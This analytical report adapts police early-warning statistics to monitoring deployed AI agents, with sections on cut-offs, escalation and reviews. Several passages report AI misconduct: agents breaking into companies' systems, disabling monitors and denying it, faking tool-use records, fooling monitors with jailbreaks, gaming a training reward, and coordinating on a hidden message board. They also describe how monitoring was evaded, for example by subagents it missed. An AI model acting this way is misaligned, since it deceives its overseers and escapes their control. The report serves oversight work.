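Even an agent that never changes will sometimes have a run of bad weeks, and the limit determines how often such a run raises a false alarm. The averages below assume that incidents are independent and that the chart starts at zero.

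| Rule | Time to a false alarm at two a week | Time to a flag at four a week |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum above 5 | About 180 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Seven incidents in one week | About 220 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Six incidents in one week | About 60 weeks | About 5 weeks |

A one-week rule can detect the change as quickly as the chart only if it raises three times as many false alarms. Raising the chart's limit by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and delays detection by slightly less than a week. With a limit of 4, for example, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 80 weeks. An operator with 200 such deployments and a limit of 5 should expect about one false alarm a week in total, so it may well want a higher limit.

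A fixed count over a longer period can also work well. A rule of 16 incidents in any four weeks would also have raised a flag in week seven, when the four-week total was 19. But somebody would have had to choose the four-week period in advance. The chart needs no preset period, and in this example it in effect started counting at the beginning of week four.

The method depends on knowing the normal rate. If the agent's true normal rate is three incidents a week, the total will drift upwards and the chart will keep raising flags although nothing has changed. A new deployment therefore needs some weeks of ordinary work, or the record of a similar deployment, before its chart is useful. If the workload varies, the operator should scale the amount subtracted in proportion, to 5.77 in a week with twice the usual number of tasks. Incidents that come in clusters will cause more false alarms than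 the table shows.

The chart can also take a statistical score as its input. Pan and colleagues mention training and calibrating a score, then applying a sequential test to it. An operator could start with plain counts and switch to a score once it has enough data to train one.

### Continuous or periodic checks

Of the six agencies that Worden and colleagues studied closely, three used rolling twelve-month counts and three reviewed officers' numbers every quarter. Staff saw drawbacks in both. A rolling count tends to flag the same officer repeatedly within a short time, because old complaints are still in the window when a new one arrives. A quarterly review avoids that but can delay help by 90 days or more for an officer who needs it. People who trusted sergeants to notice trouble themselves were more comfortable with the quarterly review.

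Few AI agents have a supervisor watching them all day, and the Hugging Face incident unfolded far too quickly for a quarterly review to catch. The operator should therefore count agent incidents continuously and keep the same incidents from raising repeated flags. It can do this by resetting the chart to zero once somebody has reviewed a flag, so that only new incidents can raise another. The old incidents should stay in the record for the next reviewer to see.

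A periodic review of all deployments, say monthly, is still useful because it may show slow changes that no single chart was set to detect, such as a rise in the normal rate from two incidents a week to two and a half.

### When people know the threshold

Carton and colleagues argue that officers can easily game a threshold they can see. If three uses of force in a period would raise a flag, an officer who already has two might avoid a situation that calls for force, or use force and not report it. They did not measure how often this happens. Some of the staff that Worden and colleagues interviewed worried that officers would do less police work to avoid a flag.

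Keeping the rule secret is an obvious response. Baltimore's 2018 policy lists no thresholds, but an article by one of the department's commanders had already described a flag after three complaints in twelve months. Secrecy also makes a flag harder to accept, since nobody can check whether it was correct. Carton and colleagues prefer a model with so many features that nobody could work out how to stay below the threshold. That would make it harder to aim for a particular number, but an officer who leaves a use of force out of the record will still lower their score.

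With AI agents, the people most likely to game a rule are the teams that run them. A team can easily do this by splitting a deployment in two. In the earlier example, a deployment averages three incidents a month, and a rule of three incidents a month flags it in 58 percent of months. If the team divides the same work between two deployments, each averages 1.5 incidents a month, and the chance that the rule flags at least one of them falls to 35 percent. The team doesn't have to hide anything, and may even have split the work for a good reason. Counting incidents by team and by model version, as well as by deployment, removes most of the benefit of splitting.

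If a developer uses flags to decide which behaviour to reward in training, the agent may learn to avoid whatever the monitor detects while keeping the underlying fault. The incident rate would then fall without the agent becoming any safer. It would therefore be wise to keep at least one monitor out of training and compare its counts with those of the others.

### Events that should not wait for a count

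Some events are serious enough that a single occurrence should raise a flag. In the survey by Worden and colleagues, 12 agencies flagged an officer after one shooting, but 30 required two and 26 required three. The higher thresholds are less worrying because a department will normally investigate a shooting regardless of its EIS. An operator of AI agents may have no separate procedure for investigating serious events, so its flagging rule has to cover them.

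A cumulative sum chart on its own handles grave incidents badly. If an agent's only incident in a week is an attempt to delete the company's backups, the chart adds one, subtracts 2.885 and ends the week lower than it began. Giving grave incidents a larger weight, as Chester does, helps, but it also lets many trivial incidents add up to the same score as one grave incident. It is simpler to keep a separate list of events that raise a flag immediately.

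The chart raises a flag when the evidence favours the worrying rate by 32 to 1, which suggests that a single event belongs on that list if it is at least 32 times as likely to come from a dangerous deployment as from a sound one. Switching off a monitor and then denying it would probably qualify, as would using a stolen password. Nobody has measured these ratios for agents, so for now the list has to rest on judgement.

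Potential harm is a separate reason for listing an event. An agent that nearly wires a large sum to a stranger may have made an innocent mistake, but the operator shouldn't wait for two more before flagging the agent. The list should still be short. If it includes every blocked request, reviewers will get urgent flags constantly, and the count will serve no purpose.

### Trend reporting in medical device law

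The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to watch for patterns of minor incidents. It has separate rules for serious and non-serious incidents. Under Article 87, a manufacturer must report each serious incident individually, usually within 15 days. "Serious" includes an incident that might have led to death or grave injury, so a manufacturer must report a dangerous near miss even if it isn't part of a pattern.

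Article 88 requires a manufacturer to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks and may create unacceptable risks to people. The manufacturer must compare the incidents over a set period with the frequency or severity it had said was foreseeable. Its plan for monitoring the device must specify that period and the statistical method.

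Much of this would suit AI agents. Because the manufacturer commits itself to an expected rate and a method, it can't easily explain away a high incident count in one quarter by choosing a new test. The rule applies to a device or a group of devices, so it can detect a fault whose incidents are spread thinly over thousands of units. An operator might similarly count incidents for a whole model version. The rule also covers severity, so it could catch a change like the one in OpenAI's unauthorised messages, which a rule based on frequency alone would miss.

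However, Article 88 does not prescribe a test, threshold or period. A manufacturer that predicts a high rate of incidents, or chooses an insensitive method, will have fewer increases to report. Regulators can assess the reports they receive and require the manufacturer to act, but they receive no report of a trend that the method fails to detect. An AI operator that adopted the same approach would need somebody outside the team to approve the expected rate and the test before the agent starts work.

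## Setting the cut-off when most flags will be false

Every flagging rule needs a cut-off, and when serious failures are rare, even a good rule raises mostly false flags. Suppose an operator has 10,000 deployments, and 1 percent of them will fail seriously within a year unless somebody steps in. Its rule catches 60 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. (All the figures about deployments and costs in this section are illustrative.)

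| | Serious failure would follow | No serious failure would follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags are correct, a precision of 10.8 percent. Most flags are false because the 5 percent error rate applies to 9,900 sound deployments, while the 60 percent detection rate applies to only 100 faulty ones. Chicago's model had a precision of about 8 percent for the same reason.

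Before any flag, the odds that a deployment will fail are 1 to 99. The rule is 12 times as likely to flag a failing deployment as a sound one (60 percent ÷ 5 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 12. The odds become 12 to 99, which is a 10.8 percent chance of failure. A flagged deployment will probably not fail, but it is about 25 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, which has only a 0.4 percent chance of failure.

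An operator that wants better precision should usually reduce false positives first. Catching 90 percent of failing deployments instead of 60 would raise the rule's precision only to 15 percent, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of sound deployments instead of 5 would raise it to 38 percent. If failures were ten times rarer, the original rule's precision would drop to about 1 percent.

The imbalance can be far more extreme in practice. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases similar to those in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flags. The first scan was still useful because it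 removed 98 percent of the transcripts from the search, but precision that low is tolerable only when another program does the reviewing.

### How accurate police flags have been

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System*, Katz, Cheon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the system in Phoenix picked the right officers and whether misconduct fell, using data on more than 2,000 officers who worked there between 2016 and 2020. To test how well it picked officers, they drew ROC curves, which plot recall against the share of sound officers wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. They concluded that the department's indicators and thresholds had low predictive validity, "none greater than 4%".

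The study's abstract does not specify what the 4 percent measures, and "predictive validity" can refer to recall, precision or the AUC, among other measures (Singh, 2013). The figure can hardly be an AUC, since 0.04 would mean that the thresholds ranked officers almost exactly backwards. If it is recall, the thresholds missed at least 96 percent of the officers they were meant to find. If it is precision, at least 24 of every 25 flags were false, though that might still be better than chance if the base rate was well below 4 percent. The figure therefore can't safely be compared with Chicago's 8 percent.

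For the second question, Katz and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in problem behaviour before and after a change. They found no significant decrease associated with introducing the system. This result would be expected if the thresholds selected the wrong officers, no matter how good the help was.

In another test, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a police department's early intervention system*, James, James and Dotson (2021) compared how flagged and unflagged officers did their ordinary work. They drew 500 incident reports at random from each group and scored the officers' performance without knowing which group a report came from. Of these reports, 667 contained enough information to score. Flagged officers averaged 80.63 percent and unflagged officers 80.27 percent, a difference well within chance. If the 667 reports were split about evenly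 between the groups, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one point worse for flagged officers to almost two points better. The flags are therefore unlikely to have picked out generally poor officers.

Kroman (2018) identifies the department as Seattle's in *Seattle's system for predicting bad cops doesn't work*. Its earlier system had been too lax. In 2011 the Justice Department found that one officer had used force 20 times in 14 months and got only a pep talk. The replacement, approved in 2015, flagged officers for triggers including complaints, uses of force and unexcused absences, and supervisors were soon puzzled to see some of their best officers on the list. Lois James, one of the researchers, told Kroman that the triggers mostly reflected where an officer worked. Flagged officers tended to be better at assessing a crisis, and when they used force, it was more likely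 to be reasonable.

The Seattle study could miss rare failures because it scored officers on a random sample of reports, which officers usually write themselves. An officer who handles 199 encounters well and beats somebody in the 200th will score well on such a sample. The study is therefore strong evidence that the flags did not find officers who were generally bad at the job, but weaker evidence about whether the flags predicted rare disasters.

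*Review of the Department's Early Warning System* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2014) examined 40 officers whom the Los Angeles Police Department fired between July 2011 and June 2013. Over five years, 13 of them had triggered no alerts and 17 had triggered one. The review found that the system generally gave no warning before the event that led to the officer's dismissal.

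According to the review's table, the 40 officers had 50 alerts, or 1.25 each. The department handled 748 alerts in one four-month period. If that pace was typical, a force of roughly 10,000 officers would generate about 11,000 alerts in five years, or 1.1 each. On that rough estimate, the dismissed officers had hardly more alerts than the average officer. Some may have lost their jobs for conduct that the system did not track, such as an off-duty crime, but an alert that most officers will eventually trigger can't do much to tell them apart.

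### Why a dismissed flag may still be correct

Denver and Los Angeles both recorded what reviewers did with their flags. Worden and colleagues report that Denver officers reached a review limit 232 times in almost three years from 2009. A board of managers, supervisors, officers, union officials and one citizen took no action in 118 of these cases. It informally notified the officer's commander in 84, asked the officer and commander for an informal response in 28, and required a formal improvement plan in two.

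In Los Angeles, supervisors closed 524 of the 748 alerts, or 70 percent, with "no action", meaning they found no pattern of behaviour posing a potential risk. Another 168 led to an informal meeting, and in 32 cases somebody had dealt with the matter before the alert appeared. About 3 percent led to a substantive response such as training or modified duties, and one alert led to a commendation.

Whether a flag is false depends on what the officer would have done later, but a dismissal records only what a reviewer thought at the time. The dismissal rates, about 50 percent in Denver and 70 percent in Los Angeles, therefore can't be treated as false positive rates. Checking how many of Denver's 118 dismissals were right would require following those officers afterwards. *Problem Officers and Problem Behavior* compares three definitions of a problem officer, one of which is an officer whom the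 system flags and a reviewer then confirms. Under that definition, every dismissed flag is automatically false, so a reviewer's decision can never be wrong.

Reviewers sometimes dismiss correct flags, and some of these errors are predictable. Worden and colleagues warn that supervisors who identify with their officers may protect them by declaring that a problem officer is not a problem. Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss flags about software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

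A fairly accurate review can still clear some deployments that will fail. Suppose reviewers look at the 555 flags, correctly clear 80 percent of the false ones and mistakenly clear 20 percent of the true ones. They uphold 147 flags, of which 48 are correct, so precision triples to 33 percent. The 408 flags they dismiss cover 396 sound deployments and 12 that will fail. That is a failure rate of 2.9 percent, almost three times the base rate, so an operator should keep the dismissed flags on record and give them some weight if the same deployment is flagged again.

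### Working out a cut-off from costs

People disagree about cut-offs partly because false flags and missed problems affect them differently. Worden and colleagues observe that many people inside police departments want to spare good officers from needless scrutiny, while court-appointed monitors and other outsiders prefer to flag more officers. It is more useful to start with the response to a flag than with the threshold, which is what both sides usually argue about.

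A response is worth its cost if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than what it costs:

chance of failure × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the response

Dividing both sides by the loss and the share prevented gives the cut-off:

chance of failure > cost of the response ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented)

Suppose a serious failure would cost $200,000. A review costs $500 and prevents 30 percent of that loss on average, because reviewers find and fix only some faults. A suspension costs $50,000 in delayed work and prevents 90 percent.

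| Response | Cost | Calculation | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | $500 | 500 ÷ (200,000 × 0.3) | 0.83 percent |
| Suspension | $50,000 | 50,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.9) | 27.8 percent |

The 555 flagged deployments have a 10.8 percent chance of failure, which is far above the cut-off for review and far below the cut-off for suspension. Reviewing all of them would cost $277,500 and prevent $3.6 million in losses. Suspending all of them would cost $27.75 million and prevent $10.8 million in losses. The same flags, with the same proportion of false positives, therefore justify a review but not a suspension. Each response needs its own threshold, because an operator that uses one for both will either suspend too readily or review too little.

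At these prices the operator could justify even reviewing deployments at random, since the base rate of 1 percent is just above the break-even rate of 0.83 percent. But unflagged deployments have only a 0.4 percent chance of failure, so reviewing them would cost about twice what it saved. Much of the rule's value comes from the 9,445 reviews that the operator can skip.

The 27.8 percent figure compares suspension with doing nothing, but the operator could also choose a review. At a 30 percent chance of failure, a review is better because it saves $17,500 on balance, against $4,000 for suspension. Suspension costs $49,500 more than a review and prevents a further 60 percent of the loss, or $120,000, so it becomes the better choice only when the chance of failure is above 49,500 ÷ 120,000, or about 41 percent. Even the flags that reviewers upheld in the earlier example, at 33 percent, fall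 short of that. They would justify a response between the two, such as removing one permission.

Average precision can also mislead an operator that is choosing a cut-off, because the decision depends on the chance of failure among the deployments nearest the cut-off. Suppose that lowering the cut-off would add 500 flags, ten of them correct. Precision across all the flags would fall from 10.8 to 6.6 percent, but the operator should still lower the cut-off, because the new flags have a 2 percent chance of being correct and a review is worthwhile above 0.83 percent. If the next 500 flags would include only three correct ones, or 0.6 percent, the operator should not lower it further.

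The size of the loss matters as much as the accuracy of the rule. If a failure would cost $20 million instead of $200,000, the cut-off for choosing suspension over doing nothing falls to 0.28 percent, below the base rate. Taken literally, that means suspending every deployment before its first incident, which is another reason to restrict an agent that could cause such a large loss from the start. Much of the loss may also fall on customers or strangers, in which case an operator that counts only its own share will set every cut-off too high.

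These inputs are all hard to estimate. Scores must be calibrated, so that about 5 percent of deployments with a score of 5 percent actually fail, but nobody can check this closely with few failures on record. The share of the loss that each response prevents is even harder to estimate, and no cut-off can justify a review that prevents nothing. However, rough figures are often enough because the two responses differ so much in cost. In the example, reviewing flagged deployments would still be worthwhile if it prevented only 3 percent of the loss.

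### When reviewers cannot keep up

The cost rule assumes that the operator can carry out as many reviews as it wants, but the work can add up quickly. In Los Angeles, a patrol officer's alert typically went through five people, from the sergeant to the bureau commander, each of whom had to open the record and approve or change the recommendation. If all 748 alerts had taken that route, the department would have made about 3,700 separate decisions in four months to arrive at roughly two dozen substantive responses. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General concluded that the system took substantial staff time and had limited predictive power.

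Anthropic ran into a similar limit with its training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could vet them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and problems began to arise faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Few operators can stop work for a month whenever a queue grows too long, so the cut-off has to account for how many flags the reviewers can handle.

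If the operator can review only 200 deployments, it should choose those where a review is expected to save the most, based on both the chance of failure and the potential loss. The cut-off then depends on staffing. If the deployments just below it have a 5 percent chance of failure, each additional review would cost $500 and save $3,000 on average (0.05 × $60,000). That is a good reason to hire another reviewer, but a manager wouldn't see it if the operator simply raised the threshold until the queue was short enough.

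Reviewers also get tired of false flags. At a precision of 10.8 percent, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without opening it would be right 89 percent of the time. Worden and colleagues interviewed police staff, some of whom complained that supervisors had to keep talking to the same officers despite repeatedly finding nothing wrong, and that this damaged trust between supervisors and officers.

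A stricter cut-off can catch more failures if reviewers tire when they have too many flags to check. Suppose reviewers with 555 flags become careless and recognise only 30 of the 60 correct ones. A stricter rule would give them 250 flags, 45 of them correct. If the lighter load let them recognise 80 percent of the correct flags, they would find 36. The rule's own recall would fall from 60 to 45 percent, but the operator would catch six more faulty deployments. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for agents, but an operator can look for it by checking whether reviewers dismiss a larger share of flags in busy weeks.

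### When flags discourage useful work

The fear that officers will do less police work to avoid a flag has some support. The best evidence comes from an earlier study, in which Worden and other researchers evaluated a four-day course for flagged officers in a large north-eastern department. They matched each trainee with a similar officer whom the system had not flagged. Arrests fell in both groups over time, but somewhat more among the trainees.

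Their later case studies do not show the same pattern. In the department they call Oriskany, annual arrests per officer fell from 32.9 to 26.8 among officers who received an intervention, and from 40.6 to 23.8 among the matched officers. There were only 19 officers in each group, so this does not refute the earlier result. Both studies cover officers who went through an intervention, and an officer whose flag a sergeant dismissed in five minutes may react differently. Seattle's chief operating officer, Brian Maxey, told Kroman that flagged officers sometimes felt punished without knowing why, and that the system damaged management's credibility.

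A team that runs an AI agent may respond to false flags much as a cautious officer would. It could remove useful tools, require approval for routine steps, or instruct the agent to refuse anything unusual. Incidents would fall, but the agent would also get less work done. The team should therefore track completed tasks and refusals alongside incidents, and count any lost work against the response.

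Training an agent on the flags themselves could do more damage. If a developer penalised the model for every flagged run, and the flags had the same 10.8 percent precision, almost nine in ten penalties would fall on runs that would have done no serious harm. Some of those runs would contain faults worth discouraging, but in others the agent might only have retried a failed connection or reported its own mistake in words that set off the monitor. A model that learned to avoid such penalties might give up too early or stop admitting errors. It would do so in every deployment that uses it, so the effect would spread further than that of one police officer becoming timid on a single beat.

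In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. When Anthropic later added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic also tries to keep the model's written reasoning out of the reward, because rewarding it could teach the model to hide its thinking.

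In training, it is safer to use flags to find the cause of the flagged behavior. If many flagged runs come from a task that the agent cannot finish honestly, the developer can repair or remove the task. A false flag then wastes an engineer's time but does not teach the model anything.

### What a false flag can be good for

Some of the people Worden and colleagues interviewed did not regard false flags as a waste. A flag makes a sergeant read an officer's record and gives the two a reason to talk, even if the record turns out to be fine. It also reminds sergeants that supervising their officers is part of the job. In two of the departments, reviewers used flags to identify commendable behaviour as well as problems.

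The same is true of agents to some extent. A reviewer may find that a flagged deployment has a password it never uses or a broken tool that produces errors, even though neither would have led to a serious failure. The cost rule can include the value of fixing such problems. If the average review yields $200 worth of small repairs, its net cost is $300, and the cut-off for a review falls from 0.83 to 0.5 percent.

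But a review of a randomly chosen deployment would also turn up unused passwords and broken tools. The benefit comes from the review, so it is a reason to do more reviews, not to keep a rule that flags the wrong deployments. The benefit also depends on the response being friendly and causing little disruption. A sergeant can turn a mistaken flag into a useful conversation, but a team whose agent has been offline for a week because of one will gain little and have reason to distrust the next flag.

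## What a flag should trigger

A flag means only that an agent's record has matched a rule. Somebody still has to find out why, and the operator has to decide how much the agent may do in the meantime. The operator can settle most of this in advance with an escalation ladder, a fixed series of responses from a quick check to suspension, each triggered by its own condition.

Police agencies have a short series of escalating responses to a flagged officer. Of the agencies that Worden and colleagues surveyed, 89 percent offered counselling by the officer's immediate supervisor, and most of the other options were courses on subjects such as driving or verbal de-escalation. About 63 percent could reassign or transfer the officer. An operator can rewrite an AI agent's instructions but usually can't retrain the model, so most of the operator's options are to restrict the agent or watch it more closely.

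AI companies have no standard escalation ladder. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry's safety frameworks disagreed on how to escalate risks, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The ladder below is therefore a proposal. Its deadlines are suggestions, except for the 30 minutes for suspension, which comes from OpenAI.

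| Step | Condition | Who decides | Deadline | What allows a return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic triage | Any flag | Software, with an AI model as first reader | 10 minutes | A known harmless cause, recorded with the flag |
| 2. Reading the logs | Triage finds no harmless cause | A reviewer outside the team that runs the agent | One working day | The reviewer finds the cause and the team fixes it |
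| 3. Heavier sampling | The cause is still unclear | The same reviewer | The same day | Enough checked tasks without a repeat |
| 4. Human approval for risky actions | The fault is real and could lead to something hard to undo | The safety team | Two hours | The fix passes repeated tests on the original task |
| 5. Reduced permissions | The fault recurs, or approvers cannot keep up | The safety team | Two hours | The same tests, with permissions restored one at a time |
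| 6. Suspension | Serious harm is likely or under way, or nobody can show that a severe alert is false | Any on-call responder can stop the agent; a named senior manager approves the restart | 30 minutes | A known cause, a tested fix and written approval |
| 7. Withdrawal of the model version | The same dangerous fault appears in deployments with different instructions and tools, and restrictions do not contain it | The head of safety, with authority over every team | One day | None for that version; its replacement starts at step 3 |

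The operator doesn't have to escalate one step at a time. If an agent switches off a monitor and denies doing so, the operator should suspend it immediately. Under the cost rule, each step also needs its own threshold because the steps differ so much in cost.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors that determine how much control an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and what its design enables it to do. Step 4 uses the first two to keep the number of approvals manageable. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 20 of which are payments or deletions, and each approval takes three minutes. Approving the 20 would take an hour. Approving all 2,000 would take 100 hours, and a reviewer with that workload would soon stop reading the requests.

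An operator can implement much of the ladder in software. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file for each deployed agent, with rules that allow an action, deny it or send it to a person. It also requires every exception to have a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. Moving an agent up to step 4 would mean changing a few rules from "allow" to "require escalation". Restrictions should also have a review date, because teams will find ways around restrictions that everyone else has forgotten.

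### When to lift a restriction

About two-thirds of the agencies that Worden and colleagues surveyed monitored officers after an intervention, for between one month and two years and most often for twelve months. For an agent, it makes more sense to set the monitoring period in tasks than in months, because one deployment may complete as many tasks in a day as another does in a year.

As after an update, the operator can be fairly confident that a repair has worked once the fault has stayed away for about three times the old average gap between incidents. For a fault that used to occur once in 2,000 tasks, that means 6,000 tasks without a repeat. For a rare fault this could take months, so the operator will have to rely more on tests that recreate the original situation.

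### The 30-minute rule

After its July incident, OpenAI connected its monitors to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. The company also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

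This rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' improvised message board and let the test continue. Under the new rule, confirming that the alert was real would have been a reason to pause the test if OpenAI had rated the alert among the most severe.

Pausing by default works best where a pause does little harm. Pausing a test wastes some computing time, but pausing an agent that schedules hospital transport could itself cause harm. An operator that wants to pause such an agent by default needs a fallback, such as staff who can take over or an older version of the agent. Half an hour is also far too long for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Only a block or a required approval before the action can prevent the deletion.

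It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it, because restarting one by mistake can repeat the failure, while a mistaken stop usually wastes a few hours of work. Under the ladder, any responder can therefore stop an agent, but a senior manager from outside the team must approve the restart.

OpenAI also responded to the July incident at the most restrictive level. It quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested how the models behaved, and some other research was slowly resuming under new controls.

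### Who should review a flag

Of the 243 police agencies in the survey by Worden and colleagues, 156 had a second-stage review. The officer's immediate supervisor did the review in 42 percent of those agencies, and internal affairs or professional standards staff did it in 21 percent. Most of the rest used command staff or a combination of reviewers.

The people Worden and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether being close to the officer helps the reviewer. Most thought the sergeant was best placed to separate a real problem from the ordinary consequences of police work. Sergeants also notice things that no database records, such as an outgoing officer becoming withdrawn. Others thought sergeants would protect their own officers, and preferred a specialist coordinator who reviews flags all the time and is better at recognising patterns. A coordinator can also dismiss obvious noise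 before it takes up a sergeant's time.

Three of the six departments studied in depth combined the two, with a coordinator screening each flag before passing it to the supervisor. In one of them, which the researchers call Sidney, a high-level committee then reviewed the supervisor's conclusion. Supporters said committees could detect problems across the department and notice when similar officers received different treatment. Critics worried that an officer's name would reach the people who decide promotions before anyone knew whether the flag was right. Some also feared that a committee would impose the same remedies on officers whose problems had different causes.

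The team that runs an AI agent may know, for example, that a supplier's website fails every Monday, which might explain a run of strange retries. But the team also has deadlines to meet and an incident record to protect, which could bias its judgment. It should therefore supply the context for a flag, and a separate safety team should decide what the flag means.

A committee would be too slow to handle individual flags, but it could meet monthly to compare flags across teams. The objection about careers matters less if the committee sees deployments and faults without the engineers' names.

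*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt single outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for problems across many tasks and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts. An engineer deciding at 3 a.m. whether to stop one agent is unlikely to notice that 50 others have the same fault, so the operator needs to assign someone else to look for problems across agents.

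### An AI model as first reader

No safety team can read every flag from thousands of agents, so an AI model will usually have to read them first. The model can read a long log in seconds, and it catches more misbehaviour when it can see the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites tests by METR in which access to reasoning raised monitors' average detection rate from 52 to 80 percent.

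An agent's own words can mislead an AI that reads them. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitors in March 2026, basic jailbreaks (text written to trick a model) reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR had warned them about the attack. In the Hugging Face incident, techniques for faking the record of tool use affected about 7 percent of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed.

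An AI reader should therefore have more freedom to escalate a flag than to close one. The operator could let it close flags only for a short list of known harmless causes, and have a person check a random sample of the closed flags. Suppose the AI reader closes 1,000 flags a month and 1 percent of those decisions are wrong. A person who checks 100 of them at random each month has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first month, and an 87 percent chance within two months.

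### Outside assessors

A safety team still works for the company whose agents it reviews. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to admit embedded assessors, independent evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

The first assessment was METR's test of Anthropic's monitors in March, in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of them. Besides the jailbreaks, METR found that the monitoring missed subagents (helper agents that another agent starts) entirely. Changing a single setting could also make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

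The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six, reviewing about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

The chief executives of both companies then promised to host embedded assessors. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

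There are too few outside assessors to read every day's flags. They would be more useful checking whether the company handles its flags properly, for example by reopening a sample of those it dismissed. METR's March test covered what activity reached the monitors and how accurate they were, but its published account does not mention any check of how people escalated and reviewed the flags.

Assessors also need somewhere to take a serious concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, then to a government body if that failed. Without this route, an assessor who disagrees with a company's decision to keep an agent running can only wait for the next public report.

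### Finding the cause

The right response depends on whether the flag came from a bad instruction, a faulty tool, a one-off event or a disposition of the model (a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way).

| Cause | Typical evidence | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | The fault stops when the instruction changes, and other models make the same mistake | Deployments with the same instruction |
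| Faulty tool | The tool gives wrong results even when a person uses it | Deployments with the same tool |
| One-off | The fault does not recur in many repeats of the task | Nothing yet, but keep the record |
| Disposition of the model | The fault survives changes of instruction and tool, and appears in unrelated deployments | Every deployment of that model version |

The most direct way to find the cause is to repeat the task in a sealed copy of the deployment, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the fault appears in 8 of 20 repeats with the original instruction and in none of 20 with a corrected one. If the correction made no difference and the true fault rate were 40 percent, the chance of seeing no faults in 20 repeats would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the instruction was almost certainly involved.

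Testing a correction takes more repeats when the fault is rarer. If the original instruction produced the fault in only 2 of 20 attempts, 20 repeats would all come out clean 12 percent of the time even if the correction did nothing. A reviewer should be just as careful about calling a fault a one-off, because a fault that does not recur in 20 repeats could still have a true rate as high as about 14 percent.

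The copy of the agent must include the deployment's instructions and surrounding software, since these changed the behaviour of OpenAI's model more than a hundredfold. It should have no access to real systems, in case it repeats the fault.

An incident can also have more than one cause. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a file "whatever it takes", and the agent uses a colleague's password. Rewriting the instruction stops the fault, so the reviewer may blame the instruction and close the case. But if other models given the same instruction stop and ask for permission, this model's disposition was part of the cause, and it may do the same thing when another instruction is carelessly worded.

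If the incidents come from a disposition of the model, the review has to extend beyond the flagged deployment, because every copy of the model shares that disposition. If 200 deployments each have one such incident about every five months, together they have about 40 a month, and repairing only the flagged deployment would prevent one incident in 200.

The safety team can widen the review without suspending all 200 by searching every log for the same behaviour, requiring approval everywhere for the one action involved, and repeating the task in a few other deployments. It should also tell the model's developer, because other companies may be running the same model without knowing about the fault.

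### Waymo and the school buses

A fleet of driverless taxis that shares one software release presents the same problem, although the taxis are not AI agents in the sense used here. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how its cars began to break this rule.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the feature began making some cars drive on after they had stopped for a school bus, because the software classified them as possibly being in its way.

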